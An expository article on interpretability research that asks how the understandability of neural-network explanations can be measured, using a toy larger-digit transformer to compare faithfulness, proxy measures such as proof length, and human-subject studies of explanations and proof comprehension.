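# Measuring how well people can understand an explanation, and whether a short proof is a simple one

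## Explanations of neural networks and the need for a measure

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Developers design the training process but not the procedure the network learns, and they almost never know what that procedure is. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. These mechanisms can be quite unlike anything a person would do. For example, one small network learned to do modular addition (adding as on a clock face, where the count wraps round) by using a Fourier transform, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

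A neural network is a long calculation. Its *weights* are numbers that are adjusted during training and then fixed. Its *activations* are the intermediate results for one particular input. In a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, *attention* is the step at which the calculation for one place in the input draws on other places. Some of the weights determine how much each place counts, and others determine what is passed along. A *mechanistic explanation* describes how a network's weights and activations produce its behaviour. Researchers usually build one by splitting the network into parts, guessing what each part does and testing the guesses. Many of these explanations concern a *circuit*, a subset of the parts that together carry out one task. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) require that a mechanistic explanation refer to real parts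 of the network, trace an unbroken causal chain and make predictions that could prove false.

A very small, hypothetical transformer receives two digits and returns the larger. One can describe it with a table that gives the larger digit for each of the hundred ordered pairs, or with the rule "give the larger". The rule covers only behaviour, so a mechanistic explanation must also include how the weights produce that behaviour. Perhaps attention concentrates on the larger digit, and the other weights copy that digit to the output. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found essentially this mechanism in real transformers they had trained to pick the largest of four numbers.

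### Faithfulness and ablation

People usually grade an explanation by its *faithfulness*, meaning how closely it matches what the network does. A companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the network's internal steps. Suppose the digit network in fact subtracts one digit from the other and uses the sign of the result. The explanation based on attention and copying would then be false, even though it would still give the right answer in all hundred cases.

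Researchers use *ablation* to examine the internal steps. They overwrite the parts of the network that the explanation treats as irrelevant, using zeros, average values or values from another input, and check whether the network still behaves the same way. The attention explanation gives no role to the order of the two digits, so a researcher could delete whatever the network computes about order and run it again. Gross and colleagues did the equivalent in their transformers. They set the position-dependent part of the attention calculation to zero, and average accuracy barely changed, from 99.92% to 99.93%.

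A test of this kind is only as good as the replacement values that the researcher happens to try. A proof removes that dependence. Gross and colleagues turn an explanation into a claim about the network's average score:

$$s = \sum_{x,\,y} p(x,y)\, f(y, M(x)) \;\ge\; b$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is the right answer to it, $p(x,y)$ is the probability of that pair, $M(x)$ is the network's output and $f$ is a scoring function. If $f$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average score $s$ is the accuracy. The number $b$ is the *bound*, the level of performance that the proof guarantees. The proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a computation $C$, applied to the weights of any network of this design, never returns a number above that network's true score. The second is a record of running $C$ on the weights of $M$, which gives $b = C(M)$.

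For the digit network, $C$ could follow the attention explanation. If the score that attention gives a digit depends on that digit alone, nine comparisons between neighbouring digits are enough to show that the larger digit always scores higher by at least a known gap, and so always receives at least a known share of the attention. Ten more checks, one per digit, test whether a digit with that share reaches the output even when the remaining attention interferes as much as possible. Together, these nineteen checks cover all hundred pairs. If the check fails for the digit 3, the proof loses the seven pairs with 3 as their larger digit (counting 3 and 3). It then guarantees only 93 right answers, a bound of 0.93, although the network may get those seven right too and have a true accuracy of 1. Gross and colleagues measure how *tight* a bound is by its ratio to the true accuracy, $b/s$, and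 call a bound near zero *vacuous*.

They describe the procedure as a pessimal ablation, in which everything the explanation leaves out takes whatever values would hurt performance most. If an explanation still gives a tight bound under those conditions, the bound can't be the result of a lucky choice of replacement values. However, the procedure also penalizes harmless imprecision, as with the digit 3.

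### Perfectly faithful and no use

Another way to explain the digit network is to run it on all hundred pairs and write down every multiplication and addition. This explanation is completely faithful, and as a proof it gives the tightest possible bound, because it establishes the network's exact accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a record of this kind the "straightforward explanation". They grant that it refers to real parts of the network and is causal, accurate, precise, consistent and testable. But it also handles every input separately, predicts nothing new and does not compress the weights at all, and they conclude that it is a valid explanation but not a good one. In *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, the slides of a talk, Gross describes "I ran the model" as an explanation that is "100% faithful!" and "100% useless for many applications!"

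Removing the working from that record leaves the table of larger digits, which has the same defect on a smaller scale. Someone who loses a line of the table can restore it from the other ninety-nine only by first finding the rule, and the rule makes the line unnecessary.

A faithful circuit can be too large to understand, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, points out. Researchers also ask a circuit to be complete and minimal, but these criteria do not rule out such circuits. A circuit is complete if it and the full network behave alike when the same parts are knocked out of both. It is minimal if every part matters under at least some combination of knock-outs. Minimality favours smaller circuits, but it excludes only idle parts, so a circuit with ten thousand parts that all do something would pass.

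At the opposite extreme, "The network always returns some digit" is short and easy to follow, but it would be equally true of a network that answered at random. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that as an explanation becomes more faithful, it comes closer to replicating the model and people find it harder to understand. The exception is a model simple enough to serve as its own explanation, which large neural networks are not. Giving up some faithfulness for readability is also risky. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that a circuit that accounts for average behaviour may miss a pathway that becomes active only under unusual or adversarial prompts, and those may be the prompts that matter for safety work. So the grade needs one component for faithfulness and another for compression or simplicity.

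The missing component does limited harm as long as people write the explanations, because no researcher would submit a hundred pages of multiplications as an account of how a network picks the larger digit. But language models now write explanations too. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.1 the tools to run its own experiments on circuits from six published analyses, and a second model judged whether its descriptions matched those of the human experts. It did fairly well, and so did a version that received a fixed batch of results instead of designing experiments. However, matching the experts was an unreliable standard, because the model showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published findings and some of the expert descriptions were themselves doubtful. For example, earlier work had labelled one component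 a "previous-token head", meaning that its attention goes to the preceding word or word-piece, but on 150 ordinary text samples the preceding item got the most attention only 42% of the time.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoided relying on experts who might be wrong by using 84 small transformers whose workings are known by design. The best of four language models assigned the right role to 79% of the components. The best score for the written descriptions was lower, at 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both studies scored agreement with a reference description, and neither of these scores accounts for length or complexity. This matters little when the model is told to write a sentence or two about each component. It would matter much more in a system that searched freely for explanations and kept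 whichever scored highest on faithfulness, because a complete record of the computation always gets a perfect score.

Gross's reason for wanting a second measure is that the existing ones are "too easy to Goodhart". Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it their target. The second measure is harder to find, though. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) calls the complexity of an explanation more elusive than its faithfulness because it depends on the interpreter's frame of reference, and regards the lack of a universal metric as a significant obstacle to automated evaluation.

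### Proxy measures and how they fail

Ideally, researchers would measure *understandability*, which is how well a given person can use an explanation to predict, check or reason about the thing explained. That takes experiments with people, which are slow and expensive, and an automated search could not run one for each of its thousands of candidates. Researchers therefore use a *proxy measure*, a quantity that is easy to compute, in place of understandability. One of the simplest is the number of characters in an explanation. It gives a sensible first result on the digit network, since "give the larger" has only 15 characters and the table has a hundred lines.

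A proxy can fail because it never tracked the target closely. For example, the expression (a+b+|a−b|)/2 also returns the larger of two digits. It has 13 characters, so by this measure it is the simpler explanation, but most people would have to try a few cases before they believed it worked.

A proxy can also track its target well enough until someone optimises it. When people write explanations in good faith, the short ones may well tend to be simple. But a search that is rewarded for saving characters can define "T" to mean the hundred-line table and return "T" as the explanation. This trick is easy to prevent by counting the definitions too, but the search will then find any loopholes that remain.

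Both failures are a current concern in interpretability. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites a network's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction corresponds to one recognisable concept. Nobody knows the true concepts inside a real language model, so researchers compare autoencoders by proxy scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked three kinds of score against artificial data from a dictionary of 16,384 known features, where one can compute how much of the dictionary an autoencoder has recovered. The results below compare each score's ranking of 35 autoencoders with their ranking by true quality, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

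| What the score measures | Rank correlation with true recovery of the features |
|---|---|
| How well a simple classifier can read a concept off a few of the autoencoder's units | 0.48 to 0.87, depending on task and setting |
| How selectively deleting units damages the detection of one concept | −0.03 at the standard setting |
| How much of a planted bias disappears when one deletes the units most tied to it | 0.65 at the standard setting, −0.64 when one deletes 500 units |

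Even at its standard setting, the bias-removal score also ranked a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 imperfect ones. The classifier score came out best, but at one common setting almost every autoencoder scored above 0.99 on the simplest tasks, while their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A proxy can evidently distinguish bad autoencoders from good ones without being able to rank the good ones.

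There is less evidence about optimisation. Chanin argues that an unreliable proxy leads people to work on changes that only look like progress. This seems right, but the audit did not include an experiment testing whether optimising a score makes it diverge from the truth. *SAEBench* (2025), the audited benchmark, had already cautioned that small gains on the field's main measure, the trade-off between using few directions and reconstructing the activations accurately, do not necessarily bring better representations.

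Chanin's method also applies to explanations in general. A score can be the same on every run and still measure the wrong thing, so the only way to test it is to compare it with the target in cases where one can observe the target independently. For autoencoders this required artificial data, while a measure of understandability has to be compared with how well people understand the explanations. For example, two researchers who count the length of a formal proof in the same way will get the same number, but their agreement is no evidence that length is related to how easy a reader finds the proof.

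Proof length is a serious candidate for measuring the simplicity of an explanation. Gross proposes to grade an explanation's mechanistic detail by how short a formal proof it permits for a fixed bound. Gross and colleagues report that shorter proofs seem both to require and to provide more understanding of the network. Other candidates include the number of entities an explanation mentions, the number of bits needed to write it down, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list these alternatives and note that different measures of simplicity may rank the same explanations differently. They treat the choice among them as an open question.

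The digit network shows that explanations can rank differently by number of symbols, by the computation needed to check them and by difficulty for a reader. The rule "Give the larger" is very short, but a machine needs a hundred runs to check it against the network, as many as for the table. If the explanation also covers the mechanism, nineteen checks may be enough, but the text is longer. A child who can recognise the digits but has not yet learned their order can use the table but not the rule. A machine can count the symbols and the computation, but not the difficulty for a reader. Which of the measurable kinds of shortness, if any, matches what a person finds simple?

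## What it means for a person to understand an explanation

Researchers can't observe understanding directly, so they test what a person can do with an explanation. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021) describes the usual approach as choosing tasks that matter in the intended setting and measuring how well people perform them. Four kinds of task are enough to define understandability for most purposes.

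In a *simulation* task, a person receives the explanation and an input and predicts the system's output. For the digit network, the input might be 7 and 4. In a *verification* task, the person also receives a proposed output, such as 4, and decides whether the network would return it. In a *counterfactual* task, the person works out how the output changes with the input. For instance, making the network return 4 instead of 7 requires lowering the 7 to 4 or less. In a *transfer* task, the person applies the idea to a new case, such as a network that takes four digits or one that returns the smallest.

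*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) lists simulation and counterfactual tasks but not verification. In its counterfactual task, people know the output and say what would have to change to get a different one. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019), people also knew the original output but predicted how a small change to the input would affect it. The 1,000 participants became less accurate on this task and on simulation as the number of operations in the model grew.

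A raw score on a simulation task can mislead, because people guess some answers correctly without any help. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore defines the utility of an explanation as a difference:

$$\text{utility} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

Someone who knows only that the digit network returns one of its two inputs, and guesses which, will be right 55% of the time, since ten of the hundred pairs contain the same digit twice. With the rule "give the larger" they should always be right, so the rule has a utility of 0.45. The hundred-line table has the same utility while the person can look at it.

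The two explanations differ on the other tasks. Someone who has the rule can apply it to four digits, but the table has no lines for that case. Neither explanation helps predict what happens when a researcher forces the network to pay equal attention to both digits. That prediction requires an explanation of the mechanism. An explanation can be easy to understand for one purpose and useless for another, so a claim about understandability should name the task.

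Verification here means that a person checks an output. A machine can also check a compact proof, but it can do so without anyone understanding the network. Confirming that a network produces an output also doesn't show that the output is correct. A person may verify that a network returns 4 for 7 and 4 and still have to notice that 4 is the wrong answer.

People can also *feel* that they understand an explanation, or like it, without being able to do any of these tasks. Researchers often measure this feeling by asking people how much they agree with a statement such as "I understand how the AI made this recommendation". These ratings are easy to collect and may predict whether people will use an explanation. Several experiments have tested whether they also predict performance.

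### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels by who takes part and what they do. In an *application-grounded* evaluation, the intended users do their real work with the explanation, as when doctors diagnose patients. In a *human-grounded* evaluation, people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Laypeople can often take part, so these experiments are cheaper and can be larger. A *functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people and relies on a proxy measure, such as the number of features a model uses.

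Proof length belongs at this last level, as do character counts and any other quantity that a machine can compute from the explanation alone. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such evaluations most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the class of models or the quantity in question. They also accept these evaluations when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. Work on compact proofs is new enough to count as immature. That would justify using proof length for now, but it would not be evidence that people find shorter proofs easier to understand.

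Evaluating explanations without people can miss differences that are clear when people are tested. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019) compared three methods for picking out the important pixels in pictures of emotional expressions. The researchers hid the other pixels and asked people and a computer model to name the emotion. People's accuracy clearly separated the three methods, but the model's accuracy gave no clear ranking. When more than 45% of the pixels were visible, people made no mistakes, while the model was right only around 60% of the time.

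### Ratings, simplified tasks and real decisions

Experiments with people can mislead too. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used the same material in a simplified task and a real one. Participants saw photographs of 24 plates of food, and a simulated AI classified each plate by whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of its nutrients. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the plates. For half of the plates, the explanation was four photographs of plates the AI had classed as similar, and for the other half it was a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

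In the prediction study, 183 people saw the true fat content and the explanation, then predicted what the AI would decide. This is a simulation task, which Buçinca and colleagues call a proxy task. Unlike a proxy measure, it still requires people to perform the task. In the decision study, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with explanations, 19 saw recommendations alone, and 18 had no AI.

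| Result | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI's decision | 64% | 64% |
| Share preferring this kind, prediction study | 62% | 38% |
| Share preferring this kind, decision study | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Both preference and trust reversed between the two studies. People predicted the AI equally well with either kind of explanation but caught its mistakes more often with the photographs, a practical difference that the simulation task did not detect. They still preferred the lists in the decision study. Their ratings of how well they understood the recommendations did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, despite the 15-point gap in accuracy.

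These results warrant some caution because the differences in average trust were small, at 0.15 and 0.24 points on a five-point scale. The two studies also differed in more than the task, since only the people in the prediction study saw the true fat content. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments almost unchanged and got the same main results.

They suggest that people who have to predict an AI must pay attention to its explanations, whereas people who have to judge a plate of food can ignore them. A further study fits this account. In it, 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, which probably made them pay closer attention, and 8 of them preferred the photographs, as in the prediction study. If attention is the cause, the simplified task may be a better guide to interpretability research than to everyday decisions, because a researcher who reads an account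 of a circuit usually studies it closely, much like the people in the prediction study. This is a guess, since nobody in these experiments was reading about a circuit.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) varied the model instead of the task. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a formula that multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and added the results. One version used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other used eight. Some people saw the numbers in the formula (the "clear" condition) and others saw only its predictions (the "black box" condition). With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price, so that only the presentation of the model varied.

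The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. The rest guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. As the researchers had expected, people who saw the clear two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, even though the model was on average more accurate than they were.

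Seeing the formula also made one kind of mistake harder to catch. The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both versions of the model added $350,000 per bathroom, so they priced it very high. People who could see the $350,000 figure stayed closer to the model's price than people who could not. They were worse at noticing that the price made no sense, even though they were better able to verify that the model would give it.

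The researchers attribute this to information overload, and their later experiments support that explanation. When people wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model, those in the clear condition corrected its mistakes better than before. When a note pointed out that an apartment had an unusual layout, the difference between clear and black-box models nearly disappeared. So the formula probably caused trouble only by drawing people's attention away from the apartment.

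The eight-feature formula described exactly how the model worked, but laypeople who saw it were the worst at predicting the model's output, worse even than those who saw no formula. The researchers noticed this only after the fact, but it held in both of the first two experiments.

Confidence was again a poor guide. In the first experiment, people with the clear two-feature model were slightly more confident in its predictions than people with the eight-feature black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not follow it more closely. In the second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, the gap in confidence was no longer significant, but the main results about simulating the model, following it and catching its mistake all recurred.

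In one of the simplified tasks Doshi-Velez and Kim list, people see two explanations and choose the better one. These experiments suggest that the task measures which explanation people would rather read. To find out which one they can use, a researcher has to give them something to do with each explanation.

### Testing whether someone has understood a proof

A proof has no output to predict, so comprehension must be tested with other kinds of questions. In 2012, Mejía-Ramos, Fuller and colleagues published a model for testing comprehension of proofs in undergraduate mathematics. It separates several levels of comprehension, and teachers can write questions for each. Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026), in *Explorable Proofs*, used the model to write and grade the questions for an experiment, which illustrates how such a test works.

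One of their theorems states that if $x$ is an integer greater than 2, then $x^2 - 1$ is not prime. The proof factors $x^2 - 1$ into $(x-1)(x+1)$ and shows that both factors are greater than 1. Students first described the proof in their own words. They then explained why the proof needs to show that $x - 1 > 1$, which tests whether they see what a step contributes. They also explained why the theorem fails for $x = 2$, where the factors are 1 and 3, whose product is prime. Students were also asked whether a weaker assumption than $x > 2$ would be enough. It would, because the conclusion fails only for 2 and −2. Finally, they described how the proof resembles that of another, related theorem.

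These questions match the tasks for neural networks fairly well. Asking what happens at $x = 2$ or under a weaker assumption is a counterfactual task, and comparing two proofs is close to a transfer task. Someone who had memorised every line of a proof could still fail both tasks.

The experiment tested software that links each step of a written proof to a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Readers can choose a value of $x$, see every step worked out for that value, and click on a statement to see which earlier steps it depends on. In the comparison condition, students had the same kind of written proof with a chatbot, Google's Gemini, and some ready-made prompts. The 16 participants were computer science undergraduates, and 15 had completed an introductory course on proofs. Each student studied one pair of theorems with the software and another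 with the chatbot, for 15 minutes each, then answered the questions without the proofs.

Students' answers to the questions, excluding the description, averaged 2.59 out of 3 after using the software, against 1.67 with the chatbot. An instructor who did not know which tool a student had used compared pairs of descriptions, and preferred those written after using the software in 77.5% of comparisons for one theorem and 90% for the other.

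The students also had to put the scrambled steps of each proof in order and leave out a few false ones. The software made no significant difference. Students placed 59% of the steps in the correct position after using it and 64% after using the chatbot. They put pairs of steps in the right relative order 93% and 95% of the time, respectively, which left little room for improvement. With only 16 students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction. Still, a student can evidently reconstruct the order of an argument without being able to say what each step is for.

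Part of the advantage in the descriptions may be in detail rather than understanding. In one comparison, the instructor chose an answer that worked through the algebra over one that outlined the strategy in plain words, because the outline was imprecise. Two other graders agreed closely on how detailed the descriptions were (0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement), but less well on how much understanding they showed (0.56). The separate questions are better evidence, since a student can't explain why the theorem fails at $x = 2$ just by copying out more algebra.

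Each proof had the same wording, symbols and steps with either tool. Students still understood the proofs better when they had worked examples and links between steps. They tried an average of 10.8 examples with the software but asked the chatbot only 2.8 questions, and Kambhamettu and colleagues think that being able to try things quickly may explain much of the result. The study did not measure how much the students remembered later or whether they could prove something new.

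Most of the students, 13 of 16, preferred the software, so in this case preference matched performance. Kambhamettu and colleagues also describe an earlier tool, *e-Proofs*, which consisted of videos with annotations linking each statement in a proof to its premises. Students liked the videos, but researchers measured no improvement in comprehension.

### People and parts of networks

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether people could understand individual *units* inside an image-recognition network. A unit is a small part of the network that responds more strongly to some images than to others. The explanation of each unit was a set of nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. People then saw two new images and chose the one they thought would activate the unit more.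 Guessing at random would be right half the time.

More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine networks. They chose correctly about 80% of the time when the explanation consisted of real photographs. Artificial images, which researchers generate to activate a unit as strongly as possible, helped less. Networks that were larger or trained on more data were no easier to understand, and none did better than GoogLeNet, a design almost ten years old at the time.

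The 80% came from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new images were the most and least activating in the whole collection. The researchers repeated the task for two networks with slightly less extreme images, taken from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs and nearly to chance with artificial images. Some units that had been easy became hard, while others were less affected. People seem to have learned to recognise the images that activate a unit most, which is a small part of knowing how it behaves.

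Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet in this way would cost about $25,000. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposed replacing the test's participants with a program that compares images. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) developed such a program into a score and checked it carefully against people's results.

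Their program makes the same choice between two images. Let $E^+$ be the images that activate the unit strongly and $E^-$ those that activate it weakly, and let $s(q, E)$ be the average similarity between a new image $q$ and the images in $E$. If $q^+$ is the correct choice and $q^-$ the other image, the score for one trial is

$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\,\big[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)\big]\Big), \qquad \Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)$$

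The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and the constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly a difference in similarity moves $p$ away from one half. If $q^+$ looks more like the strongly activating images than $q^-$ does, $p$ is above one half. The unit's *Machine Interpretability Score* is the average of $p$ over 20 trials. The similarity measure came from earlier work, which had adjusted it to match human judgements, and the researchers used 5% of the units in the human data to set $\alpha$.

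The score agreed well with the human results from the 2023 experiments, with a correlation of 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across individual units. The researchers estimate that no score could have exceeded 0.82 across units, because only about 30 people had judged each one. They then tested the score's predictions on 236 new people, using the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring untested units from each of two networks. The high-scoring units were easier than randomly chosen ones and the low-scoring units were harder, with a correlation of 0.85 between score and human accuracy.

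Doshi-Velez and Kim want this kind of validation before anyone relies on a measure that doesn't involve people. The validated measure let the researchers score more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants.

However, they validated the score only as a substitute for people on one narrow task, matching images at the extremes. An untrained network, which can't yet recognise anything, already scores above chance, apparently because many of its units respond to colour. The score jumps to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training data, then falls as the network becomes more accurate. The researchers suspect that more complex detectors replace simple ones for colours and shapes. If so, the score is highest when there is least to understand, and a developer who wanted only to maximise it would stop training after one pass.

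Most automated scoring of explanations for language models uses another language model in place of the human reader. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the two main systems. In OpenAI's 2023 system, GPT-4 performed a simulation task, in which it read a description of a feature and predicted how strongly the feature would respond to a text. EleutherAI, a research group, later cut the cost by a factor of about 150 by using open models and a simpler *detection* task, in which the model only has to pick out the texts that activate the feature. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) concerns structural shortcuts in the data for such evaluations and includes a version in which a model rates how well each word or word-piece in a text fits the description.

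These scores measure how useful a description is to a language model. A person may do better or worse with the same description, particularly if it relies on an obscure technical term that the model knows. Checking this requires a comparison with human readers, like the one for vision networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends directly measuring people's accuracy, how much more often they fix a model's errors when they have the explanation, and how much they agree on what the explanation means.

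### What the reader brings

Readers may not agree on whether an explanation is understandable, because they differ in what they already know. For example, one explanation of the small network that does modular addition is that it uses a Fourier transform. An engineer who works with signals might use this to predict which parts of the network matter and what removing them would do. But it explains nothing to someone who doesn't know what a Fourier transform is, and a useful version for them would have to begin with several pages on waves.

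Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that a user's experience affects their "cognitive chunks", the pieces in which they take in information. They add that time also matters, since a doctor at a bedside needs to grasp an explanation quickly, while a scientist may be willing to spend hours on one.

Readers also differ in what they do with a text. Drawing on earlier research, Kambhamettu and colleagues write that expert readers of proofs look for the overall idea and for methods they can reuse, and test statements on examples. Novices tend to stay with the abstract argument and not try examples that could help them. Software may therefore help novices by supplying the examples that experts come up with themselves.

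Help with reading a proof could also do too much of the reader's work. Kambhamettu and colleagues tried to remove only incidental difficulty, such as substituting values or keeping track of variables, and to leave readers to work out why each step follows. They concede that the boundary depends on the reader. For a student who is still learning to handle symbols, substituting values by hand may be part of learning to understand the proof.

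The participants in all these experiments were crowd workers, other volunteers or students. A proof about a neural network would have a different audience, mostly researchers who know linear algebra and have worked with similar networks. Some of them would need only one line for a step that a student needs a page to follow. A count of symbols or computing steps is the same for both readers, so anyone testing whether it reflects understanding first has to decide whose understanding to measure.

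## What the length of a proof is

A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is either a premise or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A machine can check every step from the form of the statements alone. The "length" of a proof can mean four things, and a proof that is short in one sense may be very long in another.

The number of symbols and the number of steps both describe the written text. Suppose the number 1 has some property D, and whenever a number has D, the next number has it too. In symbols, these premises are D1 and Dx → Dsx, where sx is the number after x, so that ss1 means 3. One can prove that 1,025 has D in 1,024 steps by starting from 1 and using the second premise once per step. But the only way to write 1,025 in this language is as a 1 with 1,024 copies of s in front of it. Each step's conclusion has one more s than the last, so the conclusions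 contain 524,800 copies of s in total.

Krajíček and Pudlák point out in *The Number of Proof Lines and the Size of Proofs* that a proof trivially has at least as many symbols as lines. Using the number of lines to bound the number of symbols from above is much harder, because a proof with few lines may still contain very large expressions if the language has function symbols, such as s.

The other two quantities are the time it takes to check a proof and the time it takes to find one. To prove that 8,051 is not prime, we can write 83 × 97 = 8,051, which anyone can check with one multiplication. Finding a factor by trying the primes in order takes 23 attempts. With numbers of several hundred digits, the search can be hopeless even though the multiplication is still quick.

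### What the compact-proofs work counts

In the compact-proofs work, the length of a proof is the amount of computation needed to check it. A slide by Gross and colleagues defines it as the "cost of running computation". Each of their proofs has two parts. The first, which they call $Q$, is a general argument that the computation $C$ never overstates a network's score. The second is a trace, the record of running $C$ on one particular network's weights.

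Gross and colleagues estimate the length from the trace alone because including $Q$ would barely change the total. Even the list of weights is much longer than any reasonable $Q$. They report both how the running time of $C$ grows with the size of the network and its inputs, and how many floating-point operations (FLOPs, the individual additions and multiplications) $C$ performs. Their program estimates the FLOPs by running $C$ on placeholder matrices that have a size but no contents.

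In the digit network, the trace is the arithmetic of the nineteen checks. $Q$ is the argument that these checks cover all hundred pairs, including why a higher attention score guarantees a larger share of the attention. A person who wanted to understand the proof would read $Q$, but the proof's length does not include it. Gross and colleagues print only the arguments for $Q$. The lengths they report are those of the traces, which they leave out and which people are not meant to read.

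This is reasonable for estimating a machine's work, because $Q$ needs proving only once for each design, and Gross and colleagues could apply the same arguments to all 151 of their main networks. But it is a poor measure of a reader's work, because the number of FLOPs would be the same whether the proof of $Q$ took one page or forty.

Counting the pages of $Q$ would not easily fix the problem either, because a long $Q$ might contain many ideas or just many inequalities. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, an interview with Filan, Gross says that such a proof has to explain two things. One is how an idealised network gets the right answer, which can involve elegant mathematics. The other is why the real network is close enough to the ideal one, and he calls the matrix calculations for this "both fiddly and somewhat lacking insight".

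Leaving $Q$ out of the length also creates a loophole. Suppose a researcher runs the digit network on all hundred pairs and finds that it is always right. She chooses a $C$ that compares the weights it receives with a stored copy of this network's weights, and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. This $C$ never overstates a network's accuracy, so it fits the template, and its trace is a single pass through the weights. But $Q$ now has to contain the hundred runs. A person would be unlikely to submit such an unreasonable $Q$, but an automated search that counted only the trace could well produce one.

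The reported lengths also omit any treatment of rounding. The arguments in $Q$ concern exact real numbers, but computers round their results, so a complete proof would have to bound the resulting error. Gross and colleagues leave this to future work and expect that existing methods can handle it.

### Why finding a proof costs nothing

Gross told Filan that he calls a proof compact if it is quick to check, however hard it was to find. The time researchers spend studying the network does not count toward the proof's length. If the proof contains a "complicated string", only the work of using the string counts, not the work of finding it. The factor 83 is a very small example of such a string.

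In the published proofs, for example, Gross and colleagues separate the main pattern in the attention calculation from the rest using the singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into simple pieces ordered by importance. They count only the operations needed to check that the pieces of a proposed decomposition point in mutually perpendicular directions and multiply out to the original matrix. The proof doesn't depend on how the program found the pieces.

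In the interview, Gross also described a string that would take far more computation to produce. His project aimed for proofs that would include an entire dataset rewritten in terms of the features of a *crosscoder*, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of all of a network's layers at once. Producing the rewritten dataset requires running the network on every data point and training the crosscoder, but none of that computation would count toward the proof's length. The checker would still have to translate the rewritten data back into activations at the first and last layers and test how pairs of features interfere, which would take roughly one run of the network for every pair. The project was four weeks old at the time, and Gross expected its bounds to be vacuous unless there were nearly as many features as data points.

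It makes sense for a measure of explanations to ignore the search, since an explanation is no worse for having taken a year to find. But a proof may then rely on a string that a machine can use easily and a person can't make sense of. For example, a reader can confirm that 83 divides 8,051 without knowing where the 83 came from. The gap between checking and understanding is much wider for a decomposition of a large matrix, or of a dataset in terms of thousands of features.

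### When a short text takes a long time to check

Gross and colleagues accept any proof system in which checking time is linear in the length of the proof, so that a proof twice as long takes about twice as long to check. They mention ZFC (the usual axioms of set theory) and the logic of Isabelle/HOL (a program for writing and checking proofs). In these systems, the length of a proof can be used as a measure of the time needed to check it, and vice versa.

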